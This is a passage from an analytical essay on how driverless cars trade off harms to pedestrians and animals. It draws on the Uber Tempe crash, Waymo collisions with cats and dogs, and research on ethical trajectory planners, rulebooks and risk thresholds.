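| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the software's design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Herzberg was also pushing a bicycle, which may have made her harder to label.

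The software predicted how an object would move from its label. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and ignored it unless it was already directly in the car's path. All of these predictions were wrong for a woman walking across the road.

Her past positions would have revealed the mistake, but whenever her label changed, the software stopped using them and treated her as a new object. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, she would have moved well over a metre towards the car's lane in one second. The label seldom stayed the same long enough for the software to compare her positions, and when it did, the assumption about lanes still made its prediction wrong.

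The software predicted 3.9 seconds before impact that she would travel along the next lane. The car was then 74 metres from the point where it hit her, and it could have stopped in time by slowing at less than 3 m/s², much gentler than an emergency stop.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. A feature called action suppression then blocked braking for one second. Uber had added it because false alarms might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. The software did not warn her that the second had begun.

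After that second, the car still didn't brake hard. Uber had limited its braking to 7 m/s² and programmed it to brake that hard only if doing so would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable, the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was going 39 mph, and didn't brake until after the impact.

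Even without the one-second delay, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. It was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Without that limit, immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. The earlier labelling and prediction errors had already used up the time in which moderate braking could have saved her.

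The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, and it concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor. Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving, without fully replacing it, so no other system could brake when the operator didn't.

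Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision. Uber told the NTSB that, by its own assessment, the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, as Fortune (2019) reported.

Software that switches between "child" and "dog" could fail in the same way if each change of label starts a new prediction and erases the record of the object's past movement. The remedy is to track an object's position and movement separately from its label. An object that has moved two metres towards the car's lane should count as moving, even if the software cannot tell what it is.

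### Cats and dogs that driverless cars have hit

A Waymo car ran over and killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco, at about 11.40 pm on 27 October 2025. Waymo said that the cat had "darted under" the car as it drove away, but two witnesses told Mission Local (2025), a local news site, that KitKat had first sat in front of the car for about seven seconds.

The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) published video from the shop's cameras. It shows a woman crouching at the front of the car seconds before it pulled away, as SFist (2025) reported. She was trying to lure the cat out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong.

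Waymo's account and the witnesses' may both be partly true, since a cat can sit still and then dart. Waymo has not released the car's video and, according to Mission Local, declined to answer further questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the software failed to detect the cat, detected it but lost track of it, or registered it as gone.

In a crash report that appears to describe KitKat, Waymo told NHTSA that the car's rear right tyre hit the cat as the car left a pickup point. Sensors on a car's roof and sides point outwards, so they can't detect an animal that is already underneath. Better labelling alone would not fix this. The software would have to keep track of something that had gone under the car and not come out, just as Waymo's software keeps track of a vehicle that has disappeared behind a truck. It could then wait, or ask a remote worker or passenger to check. A person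 crouching by the bumper is a reason to wait even if the software has never detected the cat.

About a month later, on a Sunday evening, a Waymo car carrying a family ran over a small dog in the same city. Waldron, a reporter at Mission Local, quotes a passenger who heard yelping but had not seen the dog beforehand. Waymo confirmed the collision and described the dog as unleashed, but did not say publicly whether the car had braked. San Francisco's animal control agency told KTVU of unconfirmed reports that a vet had put the dog down (*Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*).

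Waymo gave a fuller account of a June 2026 collision that closely resembles the guiding example. It told NHTSA (2026) that a dog came out from between two parked cars in San Francisco at 11.18 pm. The car, which NHTSA's file lists at 16 mph, slowed and steered left, but the dog kept going and hit the car's front right side. Its leash ended up under the tyre, and Waymo reported that the dog was injured.

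A leash is thin enough for sensors to miss, so the car should keep braking in case the dog's owner is close behind.

In another case, Waymo told NHTSA that a driverless car had braked heavily for a small dog that ran out from between parked cars. The front tyre hit the dog just as the car was coming to a stop, and the injured dog ran back to the pavement. Waymo did not say in the report whether the software had recognised a dog or just an obstacle.

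A more troubling collision happened in Phoenix in December 2024, when a Waymo car hit a dog lying motionless in its lane at night. The car was travelling at 30 mph, according to NHTSA. The dog may already have been dead, but it had not jumped out from behind anything, and a small child who had fallen in the road might also be a low, still shape. If the software detected the dog and concluded that the car could safely drive over it, the same kind of mistake could endanger people.

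### Driving on after a collision

The car that hit the dog in late 2025 kept going. The father on board wrote on Reddit that his wife and children were screaming while he tapped the screen and couldn't work out how to stop the car. He walked back from a few blocks away, where he could still hear the dog. He thought a human driver might also have hit the dog, but would certainly have reacted differently to a bump followed by screaming. Waymo called him the next morning and, by his account, sent staff to look for the dog's owner and offer help with a vet.

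After KitKat's death, a witness told Mission Local that he had seen the car swerve in front of him and drive off faster than a person would on that street. In an earlier case, Waymo reported to NHTSA that when one of its cars hit and killed a cat in Phoenix in April 2022, the car braked before a test driver took over and stopped it. A car with no one in the driver's seat needs another way to detect that it has hit an animal.

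It is hard for a car to detect that it has hit a small animal. If a two-tonne car hits a 10-kilogram dog at 15 mph, the car slows by less than 0.1 mph, far too little to trigger the airbag sensors. Driving over an animal jolts the car more, but so does driving over a pothole. Software could compare the jolt with its map of the road, check whether an object it was tracking has vanished under the car, and listen for screaming. The father suggested a check on passengers when the car detects panic.

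A car that can't identify what it has hit may have hit a person. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software classified the collision incorrectly, and the taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A car should therefore stay where it is after an unexplained impact until somebody has checked around and beneath it, unless staying would put people in greater danger. This delays passengers and the traffic behind, sometimes because of a pothole, but it protects an injured child or dog even if the car can't tell which it has hit.

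### How many animals?

Late in 2025 an American animal-welfare group counted at least 14 collisions between Waymo cars and animals since mid-2021, including five deaths (No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog*). It said the count came from public data. Eleven of Waymo's individual reports to NHTSA make the count plausible but do not confirm it. The dated reports run from April 2022 to June 2026, and three of the eleven record the animal's death.

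In six of the eleven cases, the animal came out from among parked or queuing vehicles. In Tempe in January 2025, for example, an animal emerged from a gap in a line of stopped traffic and was killed by a car travelling at 21 mph, according to NHTSA. Waymo told NHTSA about a collision with an apparent cat that came from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street in Austin, and reported a similar collision there in the same month. In Phoenix in May 2025, an animal ran into the side of a car that was returning to its lane after passing two parked vehicles, according to NHTSA's records.

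Only three of the eleven reports clearly describe the car slowing before it hit the animal. Most of the others don't mention braking, which may mean that the car didn't brake or that Waymo left it out. NHTSA's records don't include the label the software gave the animal, so we can't tell from them how many of these collisions began with the software failing to recognise it.

*The Death of KitKat*, an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes, describes how a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023. Waymo called the collision "unavoidable". Six weeks later, a Cruise taxi in the city hit a Labrador, which survived. According to the newsletter, so few incidents can't establish a trend.

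At least two more collisions have happened since the group published its count. In May 2026 a car hit a domestic animal that ran into the road in Los Angeles, and in June a car hit the San Francisco dog. Waymo told NHTSA that the car in Los Angeles had slowed and that the animal was injured. If the figure of 14 was right, these collisions brought the total to at least 16. The true number is probably higher, because a car can run over a small animal such as a squirrel without anyone noticing.

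## How can a trade-off between harms be written into driving software?

Engineers can give each harm a weight and have the planner add up the weighted harms, or they can rank rules so that a lower rule counts only among options that do equally well on the higher ones. Weights can let enough small harms outweigh a grave one, while a strict ranking may make a car run over a dog to avoid a negligible risk to a person. A threshold can prevent both results, but somebody has to choose its value. On plausible numbers, the car should brake for the small figure between parked cars under either method if there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the figure is a child.

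### Putting a number on an injury

A planner that uses weights needs the risk to each person, calculated by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do. If a car has a 2 per cent chance of hitting a cyclist and the harm would be 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the risk is 0.01. A 1 per cent chance of the worst possible harm is also a risk of 0.01, so the planner treats the two as equally bad.

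Crash statistics can supply the harm. Erik Rosén and Ulrich Sander, whose comparison of impact speeds Davnall quoted, fitted a curve to German crashes in which the front of a car hit an adult pedestrian:

$$P(\text{death}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6.9 - 0.090v}}$$

Here $v$ is the impact speed in km/h. The table applies the curve to the earlier example, in which a car travelling at 30 mph meets a figure 15 metres ahead.

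| What the driverless car does | Impact speed | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes fully | 11 mph | 0.5% |
| Brakes fully, 0.2 seconds later | 18 mph | 1.3% |
| Brakes more gently for the driver behind | 20 mph | 1.8% |
| Doesn't brake | 30 mph | 7.2% |

Gentler braking makes the pedestrian more than three times as likely to die. The curve describes adults, so an engineer who uses it for a five-year-old is guessing. It also gives a 0.1 per cent risk of death at 0 km/h, an error that an engineer has to correct before comparing very small risks.

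Most people whom a car hits at these speeds survive, many with serious injuries, so a planner needs a measure that covers more than deaths. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, define harm as the probability of an injury at least as serious as a broken thigh bone. They start with how much the collision changes each party's speed:

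$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\, v_{\text{rel}}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two masses and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed at which they meet. If a two-tonne car hits a 20-kilogram child at 20 mph, the child's speed changes by 19.8 mph and the car's by 0.2 mph. The child therefore suffers nearly all the harm. Geisslinger's team then put $\Delta v$ into a curve of the same shape as Rosén and Sander's, which they fitted to US crash records. People in vehicles and people outside them get separate curves.

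Fitting a curve to crash records can introduce an unintended bias. For people in vehicles, the harm also depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Every moving car in the records had a driver but many had no front passenger, so impacts on the driver's side looked more harmful. A planner using the raw figures would have shifted risk towards the passenger's side. Geisslinger and colleagues corrected this by making the harm estimates symmetrical for the two sides.

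They left out age and sex on purpose, and they don't say whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. Their scale covers only injuries to people, so hitting a dog scores zero.

### A planner that shares out risk

Like other planners, the one that Geisslinger and colleagues built at the Technical University of Munich picks the path with the lowest cost. But it also calculates the risk that each path creates for each road user. Before scoring the paths, it sorts them into four levels of validity, and the car chooses only among those in the best level available.

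The sorting step includes a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car has to stay behind the cyclist. The limit has to be above zero because a car allowed no risk would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. When every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores comfort and journey time and considers only risk.

The risk part of the cost function is

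$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where each $w$ is a weight that somebody has to choose. (The preprint prints the last term as $J_B$, which would cancel the first, but the text makes clear that it should be $J_R$.)

- $J_B$ is the average risk to all road users, so a low value means a low total risk.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. It penalises paths that put most of the danger on one person.
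- $J_M$ depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. Raising that harm to a power keeps it from swamping the other terms. With a power of 5, for example, a harm of 0.5 becomes 0.03.
- $J_R$ reduces the weight on the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

An earlier cost function, which Geisslinger and others published in 2021, covered total risk, equal treatment and priority for the worst-off.

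To decide who is responsible, the software works out the area each road user could reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a collision would happen outside that area, the software holds that road user responsible. Motor vehicles always carry a little responsibility because they create most of the danger, and a driver who runs into the car in front carries more. The team hope this will discourage pedestrians from relying on driverless cars to stop when they step out.

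A five-year-old who runs out from between parked cars may well be breaking a rule, but she isn't exploiting the car's brakes. This term would still reduce her protection when she needs it most. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise a similar problem with someone who runs into the road to escape an attacker, and accept that the software will have limited information. Since software is also poor at telling children from adults, the safest correction is not to apply the reduction to any pedestrian.

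The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weight, but left out responsibility because the simulated road users didn't react to the car. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner, which considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk.

Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard planner for every group. In the 100 highest-risk cases for each group, the ethical planner put its own car at about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the people in the car, because a collision hurts them more.

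The simulated collisions were less encouraging, because the total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The researchers attribute this to errors in their risk model and the small number of collisions. They may be right, but the main evidence for the planner then depends on the same risk formula that it was built to minimise. According to a university press release on Presseportal, they had validated the planner only in simulation at the time, but were planning road tests with a research vehicle called EDGAR.

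### What happens when the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticise the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to the summary in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argue that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

Priority for the worst-off illustrates the first complaint. The planner uses a principle that the philosopher John Rawls proposed for the basic institutions of a society, which affect people throughout their lives. It doesn't follow that a car should apply it to every manoeuvre.

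The second complaint is easy to confirm with invented numbers. A car passing a child at the kerb can stay on course, or it can move away from the child and closer to a cyclist who was safe.

| | Risk to child | Risk to cyclist | Average risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on line | 0.020 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| Move over | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.005 |

Total risk is lower if the car stays on its line, but the risk is shared more equally if it moves over. With equal weights, staying scores 0.0300 and moving scores 0.0175. The car takes the path with the lower score, so it moves over, even though this adds more risk for the cyclist than it removes for the child. It would stay on its line only if equality had less than a sixth of the weight of total risk. The worst possible harm is the same on both paths, so it doesn't affect the result.

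Geisslinger and colleagues combine several principles because they think none is enough by itself, and they use weights to settle conflicts between them. A conflict alone therefore doesn't refute the planner. But they don't argue for any particular weights. They leave that choice to user studies and public agreement, and suggest that countries or even individuals might choose differently. Individual choice would be hard to defend here, because a passenger who lowered the weight on other people's safety would be choosing a greater risk for the child.

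Some weights also produce results that nobody would want, such as raising one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose the risk to a child is 0.020 and the risk to a passenger is 0.001. With equal weights for total risk and equality, the score is 0.0295. If another path raised the passenger's risk to 0.005 and left the child's risk unchanged, the score would fall to 0.0275, and the planner would choose that path. This can happen whenever equality has more than half the weight of total risk. A car may rarely have such a path available, but the simulations used equal weights.

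The responsibility term, as printed, has a similar fault. $J_B$ divides each person's risk by the number of road users, but $J_R$ doesn't. With four road users, each person's risk has a weight of a quarter in $J_B$. If the software held one of them half responsible, $J_R$ would subtract half of that person's risk, leaving a weight of minus a quarter. Putting that person in more danger would then improve a plan's score on these two terms, which the team specifically wanted to prevent. Dividing by the number of road users in both terms solves the problem.

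Averaging risk also creates a problem in normal driving, when comfort and journey time count too. If a child alone on a street faces a risk of 0.010, the average risk is 0.010. If nine people who are in no danger are also there, the average falls to 0.001, but the penalty for a slower journey stays the same. The car would therefore do less to protect the child on a busier street.

### Risk from the other person's position

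*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* raises a different objection, that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's perspective. A driverless car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may locate both vehicles precisely and calculate that it can safely cut in, but the other driver hasn't seen it and may be about to change lanes.

The proposed planner therefore also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. It has three settings. The egoistic setting counts only the risk the car estimates for itself, the altruistic setting counts only the risk from everyone else's position, and the collective setting averages the two.

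In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective setting reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with the egoistic setting. It raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. The ranges come from different assumptions about how well others could predict what the car would do. At T-junctions, which made up 547 of the scenarios, the car covered only about 1 per cent less distance than on the egoistic setting.

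The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk, but others were not consistently much safer than under the collective setting. At T-junctions, the car also covered up to 11 per cent less distance. So even someone who cares mainly about people outside the car has a reason to give weight to the passengers' safety too.

These percentages are changes from different starting levels, so subtracting them would be misleading. The other road users followed fixed paths whatever the car did, and the researchers set the uncertainty levels by hand. The scenarios cover junctions, merging and a highway, but none involves a child running into the road. The planner used much the same formula for severity from both positions, so the tests provide little evidence about how to protect people who would be hurt more.

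Still, the idea applies to the parked cars. A child with her back to the road can't predict what the driverless car will do, even if it has tracked her perfectly for several seconds. A planner that allowed for this would slow down sooner for her than for an adult watching the car approach.

### Braking when the label is uncertain

Geisslinger and colleagues allow for uncertainty about where road users will go, but not about what they are. When the car detects a small figure, the greatest uncertainty may be whether it is a child or an animal.

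Let $p$ be the probability that the figure is a child, $H$ the harm to the child that braking would prevent, and $B$ the expected harm to other people from braking. Even if the planner gives a dog no weight, braking does less harm than carrying on when

$$pH > B, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{B}{H}$$

Suppose that not braking would give a child a 30 per cent chance of serious injury, so $H$ is 0.3, and that hard braking creates a 2 per cent chance of a collision from behind with a harm of 0.01, so $B$ is 0.0002. The limit is 0.0002 divided by 0.3, or about 0.07 per cent. A car that never brakes hard for dogs would still have to brake hard for this figure unless the software was more than 99.9 per cent sure that it wasn't a child.

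A swerve is different because it can endanger people who were safe. If it has a 5 per cent chance of hitting somebody, with a harm of 0.2, then $B$ is 0.01 and the limit rises to about 3 per cent. In the earlier example, the software gave the figure a 45 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, which is far above both limits. On these numbers a swerve would do less harm than carrying straight on, but the car should also compare it with braking, which would usually prevent most of the same harm at a fiftieth of the risk to others. In *Enter Technico*, a review of a later book by Paulo and Kirchmair, Hölzer (2025) also argues for braking as the default.

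The rule "not for a dog" therefore matters for hard braking only when the software has almost ruled out a child. It is difficult to become that certain. Suppose children and dogs run out equally often on a street, and the software labels 95 per cent of the dogs and 0.5 per cent of the children as dogs. Among the figures with that label, the share of children is

$$\frac{0.005}{0.005 + 0.95} \approx 0.5\%$$

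That is nearly eight times the limit for braking. To get below that limit, the software would have to mislabel fewer than about one child in 1,600. Outside a school where ten times as many children as dogs run out, the share would be 5 per cent, which is also above the limit for swerving.

A neural network's score of 99.95 per cent isn't enough to establish that an object is a dog, because such scores often don't match how frequently the network is right. Engineers have to check them against real cases, a process they call calibration. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.07 per cent of the objects labelled as dogs with this score are children, they would need about 4,500 independent cases with no children among them, far more than the few dozen animals that the nuScenes dataset may contain.

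If the figure is certainly a dog, the same ratios justify hard braking only if the dog's injury is weighted at more than 1/1,500 of a child's, and swerving only if it is weighted at more than 1/30. A planner that weighted a dog's injury at 1/1,000 of a child's would brake hard for the dog but wouldn't swerve.

These limits change with the numbers used to calculate them. If the driver behind is too close to stop, a collision is certain instead of 2 per cent likely, and the limit for braking rises to 3 per cent as well. If braking can only soften the impact with the child, $H$ is smaller and the limit rises. If the road is empty, the limit for braking falls close to zero.

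A penalty for discomfort can raise the limit without anyone noticing. Suppose an engineer responds to complaints about sudden stops by adding a penalty of 0.001 for each hard braking. The total penalty for braking is now 0.0012 and the limit is 0.4 per cent, six times as high as before. The weight on children is unchanged, but the car no longer brakes for a figure with a 1 in 300 chance of being a child. Some penalty for discomfort is reasonable, but whoever sets it should calculate its effect on the limit.

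### Six dogs against one person

The simplest way to include animals is to give each kind of victim a fixed number of points. *Should we trust driverless cars to keep us out of danger?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), by computing professor Bill Buchanan, describes a scheme in which a human is worth 10 points, a cat 4, a dog 2 and a horse 1. The car adds up the points for every person and animal it would hit on each path and takes the path with the lowest total.

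Five dogs count as much as one person under this scheme, so the car would hit a person to save six dogs. It would also hit a person to save three cats. The version by Buchanan (2015), in *The biggest ethical dilemma with driverless cars*, gives a human 20 points, so it takes eleven dogs to outweigh a person. Neither version explains its numbers, and Buchanan offers the scheme as one of three possibilities and doesn't recommend it. One of the others would minimise injuries and treat every living thing the same, so two dogs would outweigh a person.

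The points cause more problems when a car weighs small probabilities of harm, which it will do often, than when it meets six dogs at once, which will hardly ever happen. If hitting a person counts for 10 points and hitting a dog counts for 2, a 20 per cent chance of hitting a person counts the same as certainly hitting a dog. The car would therefore accept a 19 per cent chance of hitting a person to save one dog. Almost nobody who thinks a person is worth five dogs in a thought experiment would accept that on a real street.

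Giving the horse a single point is a different mistake, because it leaves out the danger to passengers. A horse may weigh half a tonne, and its body can come through the windscreen, so hitting one is much more dangerous for passengers than hitting a dog. A planner has to count that danger separately from whatever value it assigns to the horse's life.

Buchanan also asks what would happen if the passengers had points. A car carrying one person would then drive into a wall to spare six dogs, assuming the crash would kill the passenger. He describes a study in which Jean-François Bonnefon found that people approved of cars that minimised deaths, but were keener for others to travel in them than to do so themselves.

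A higher ratio solves most of the problem of adding up harms. If a person counts for as much as 100,000 dogs, no pack that a car could meet will outweigh one person, and the car will accept only tiny risks to people to spare a single dog. For one car, adding up is therefore a smaller problem than choosing the ratio. But some people believe that no number of dogs could outweigh a person, and no finite ratio can express that.

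### Ranking rules instead of adding

Engineers can write a trade-off between harms as a ranked set of rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a rulebook that orders a car's rules by importance and measures how badly an outcome breaks each one, such as how far the car crosses a lane line. Even a small violation of a higher rule is worse than any violation of a lower one. They also work out which changes engineers can make to a rulebook without upsetting its existing priorities, which is useful when a company has to combine law, ethics and local driving habits.

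Suppose a rulebook has four rules, in this order: avoid harm to people, avoid hitting dogs, stay inside the lane line, and keep the ride comfortable. A dog runs into the road, and the car has four options (all the numbers are invented).

| Option | Risk to people, road empty | Risk to people, vehicle behind | Dog | Over the line | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 0 | Hit | No | None |
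| Brake gently | 0 | 0.00001 | Hit | No | 3 m/s² |
| Brake gently and move over | 0 | 0.00005 | Missed | 0.5 m | 3 m/s² |
| Brake fully | 0 | 0.0002 | Missed | No | 7 m/s² |

On the empty road, all four options tie on harm to people. The rule about dogs eliminates the two that hit the dog, and the lane rule eliminates moving over. The car therefore brakes fully, even though this is the least comfortable option. If the figure were a child, the top rule would eliminate the same two options and the result would not change. In neither case does anyone have to decide how much discomfort would equal the harm of hitting a dog.

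When another vehicle is behind the car, only one option poses no risk to people, so the top rule is enough to choose it. The car holds its speed and runs over the dog. It doesn't brake even gently, because that would add a 1 in 100,000 risk to people.

Leon Sütfeld, who led the driving-simulator study, objects to strict priority for this reason in The Christian Science Monitor's *Should a self-driving car ever run people over on purpose?* He argues that categorical rules often fail to produce reasonable decisions in complex situations.

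Software calculates risk to many decimal places, so two options almost never carry exactly the same risk. If the top rule compares those numbers, it will determine the choice in nearly every case, and the rules about lanes and comfort, as well as those about dogs, will almost never affect what the car does.

For an uncertain figure, a strict ranking gives the same answer as the earlier calculation. The risk to people is $pH$ without braking and $B$ with braking, so the top rule requires braking whenever $p$ is more than 0.07 per cent. As with weights, this works only if the planner receives the probabilities, not just the most likely label.

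### A threshold brings the number back

The usual fix is to treat very small risks to people as zero. Suppose the top rule ignores any risk below 0.0005. All four options in the table then tie on harm to people, even with a vehicle behind, and the car brakes fully for the dog. Unlike weights, the rule still guarantees that the car won't make a swerve with a 0.01 risk to people, however many dogs that would save.

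But a threshold of 0.0005 means the car may accept up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody to save a dog. If a company's cars face this choice 10,000 times a year, the threshold permits up to five serious injuries a year on average. Engineers who adopted ranked rules to avoid comparing people with animals have still made that comparison by setting the threshold, and they need to defend it as they would defend a weight.

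A single threshold also applies to every lower rule. When no dog is present, the four options still tie on harm to people, and the car compares them on lane lines and comfort. It could then accept a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious injury for a smoother ride. If it did this in 1,000 manoeuvres a day, it could cause a serious injury every two days. Each lower rule therefore needs its own threshold, perhaps 0.0005 for a dog and one in a billion for comfort.

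How the software applies the threshold also matters. Suppose it treats two options as tied whenever their risks to people differ by less than 0.0005, and then prefers the one that is better for the dog. Three options carry risks to people of 0, 0.0004 and 0.0008, and give the dog a 90, 50 and 10 per cent chance of dying, respectively. The middle option beats the one safest for people, and the riskiest beats the middle one, because each pair ties on risk to people and the riskier option is better for the dog. But the safest beats the riskiest, since their risks differ by more than the threshold. Every option loses to another, so the planner has no best choice. Comparing each option with a fixed limit avoids this problem.

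The maximum acceptable risk in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues is a fixed limit of this kind. The planner gives human safety priority above that limit and otherwise weighs risk against comfort and journey time. Adding a small weight for animals below the limit would let the car brake for a dog without letting any number of dogs justify a large risk to a person. It would also avoid a threshold where a risk of 0.00049 is ignored and one of 0.00051 overrides everything else. Combining a limit with weights looks better than using weights or ranking alone, but it requires two numbers, the limit and the weight given to animals, and both are open to dispute.

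Iyad Rahwan, a researcher behind the Moral Machine, told The Christian Science Monitor that people should stop looking for the correct answer to rare dilemmas and agree on an acceptable balance of risks. Such an agreement would have to include these two numbers, within any legal limits.

### What companies disclose

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks for the driverless-car company nuTonomy and state that it used them on its cars. Companies rarely make such public statements about how they encode priorities. nuTonomy has since become part of Motional, and the 2019 paper can't show how Motional's cars rank harm to a dog today.

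Waymo has described the layer of software that checks its planner's paths, but it doesn't appear to have published what counts as a harm in its planner or how much weight each harm gets. Other companies that run driverless cars don't seem to have published this either. Some may have no list of harms and weights, because a learned planner can trade off harms without anyone having written down a weight.

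The most detailed public account of a company's trade-offs came from the NTSB's investigation of the Tempe crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. The public learned only after the crash that Uber's software delayed hard braking for one second and did not brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. Both rules increased the risk to pedestrians in order to reduce unnecessary braking.

Geisslinger and colleagues published their code, so anyone can change a weight and see what the simulated car does. A company could allow a similar check without revealing its software. A regulator could run the software through the same simulated street many times, making a figure in the street look a little less like a child each time, and record when the car no longer brakes hard. Repeating the test with a vehicle close behind would show how much risk to people the software allows in order to avoid hitting something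 that might be a child, and then something that is certainly a dog.

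## Can a good driver's moral judgement be written down or learned in full?

Nobody has written down everything a good driver takes into account, or shown that software can learn it all from examples. But a car only has to behave acceptably when, for example, a small figure appears between parked cars, and engineers can specify much of what that takes. Learned software copes better than written rules with facts that the rules don't mention, but it also picks up bad habits from the people it copies, and its priorities are hard to identify.

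### The case against rules

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that programmers could not give an autonomous weapon the moral judgement a soldier needs. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) calls this the anti-codifiability objection. Soldiers should be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, so a weapon that replaces soldiers should be able to do so too. Applied to driving, the argument runs:

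1. Choosing rightly in every situation on the road takes moral judgement.
2. No list of rules that a machine could follow mechanically captures moral judgement.
3. Computers can only follow such rules.
4. So a computer cannot choose rightly in every situation on the road.

Purves and his co-authors think there is a strong reason not to leave life-and-death decisions to machines, but that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh it.

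Many philosophers accept that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules. Jonathan Dancy defends a radical version of this view called particularism, on which a fact that favours an action in one case can count against it in another. For example, if a dog has almost cleared the car's lane, that is normally a reason to ease off the brakes. But if a child is holding the dog's lead, it is a reason to brake harder, because the dog is pulling the child into the lane. John Stuart Mill held the milder view that rules are useful but always have exceptions, so people need judgement to apply them.

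The weakest premise is that computers can only follow such rules. A neural network runs on a program, but nobody has written a rule into it for each kind of case, and its response to one fact can depend on hundreds of others. Human drivers don't consult a complete list of rules either. The lack of a list therefore doesn't rule out good judgement in a network, though this doesn't show that today's networks have it.

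### Adding facts about the dog

Engineers might start with a simple rule that a car should brake fully for a dog if the road behind is empty, and gently if a vehicle is close behind. Each of these facts seems to call for an exception to the rule.

| Added fact | Why it matters | What a longer rule could include | What the car may not perceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a guide dog with its owner | The owner may be a step behind and unable to see the car | Brake for an animal beside a person as if for the person | The owner and the harness, if a van hides them |
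| A child is holding its lead | The dog may pull the child into the road | Assume that somebody may be following any dog | The lead, which is very thin, and the child |
| It is a wolf | It has no owner behind it, and may belong to a protected species | A separate label and weight for wolves | The difference between a wolf and a large dog |
| The vehicle behind is a crowded bus | Standing passengers may fall if the bus brakes hard | Count the people in the vehicle behind | How many passengers are standing |

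The same rule applies to the bus. In the earlier calculation, hard braking caused an expected harm to others of 0.0002, and the car had to brake hard if the chance of a child was above 0.07 per cent. Suppose 30 people are standing on the bus and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious injury if the car brakes hard. The expected harm rises to 0.003, and the threshold for braking hard rises to 1 per cent. The car should still brake hard for a figure that is 45 per cent likely to be a child. If the figure is certainly a dog, hard braking is justified only if the dog's injury counts for more than a hundredth of the child's. The car can't detect how many passengers are standing, but it could be programmed to assume that a bus at rush hour is full.

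The guide dog and the lead also change the probability that a person is close to the dog. Neither a human driver nor the car can see a child behind a van, but this limit on perception doesn't show that moral judgement can't be codified.

People disagree about how much a wolf's life matters compared with a dog's, and more facts about the street cannot settle that question of values. Even if they agreed, a car might mistake an Alsatian for a wolf and wrongly rule out an owner following behind, so it should allow for an owner whichever of the two it detects.

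Combinations of facts are harder to handle, because twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, too many for engineers to write a rule for each. A formula that adds up a fixed contribution from each fact needs only 20 numbers, but it works only if each fact always counts in the same direction. Particularists deny that facts behave this way, and the dog that has almost cleared the lane shows why. Engineers could cover this case by adding a number for every pair of facts, 190 more in all. A network can learn larger combinations without anyone listing them. So the importance of context makes the rules longer, but doesn't by itself make them impossible to write.

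The more serious problem is that engineers may leave out a relevant fact because they never thought of it. If a woman on the pavement is holding an empty lead and shouting a name, a human driver will slow down before any dog appears. A woman crouching in front of the Waymo car that killed the cat KitKat was a similar clue. Engineers can add a rule once they have thought of such a case, but they can't know how many others they have missed.

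### How much judgement does a car need?

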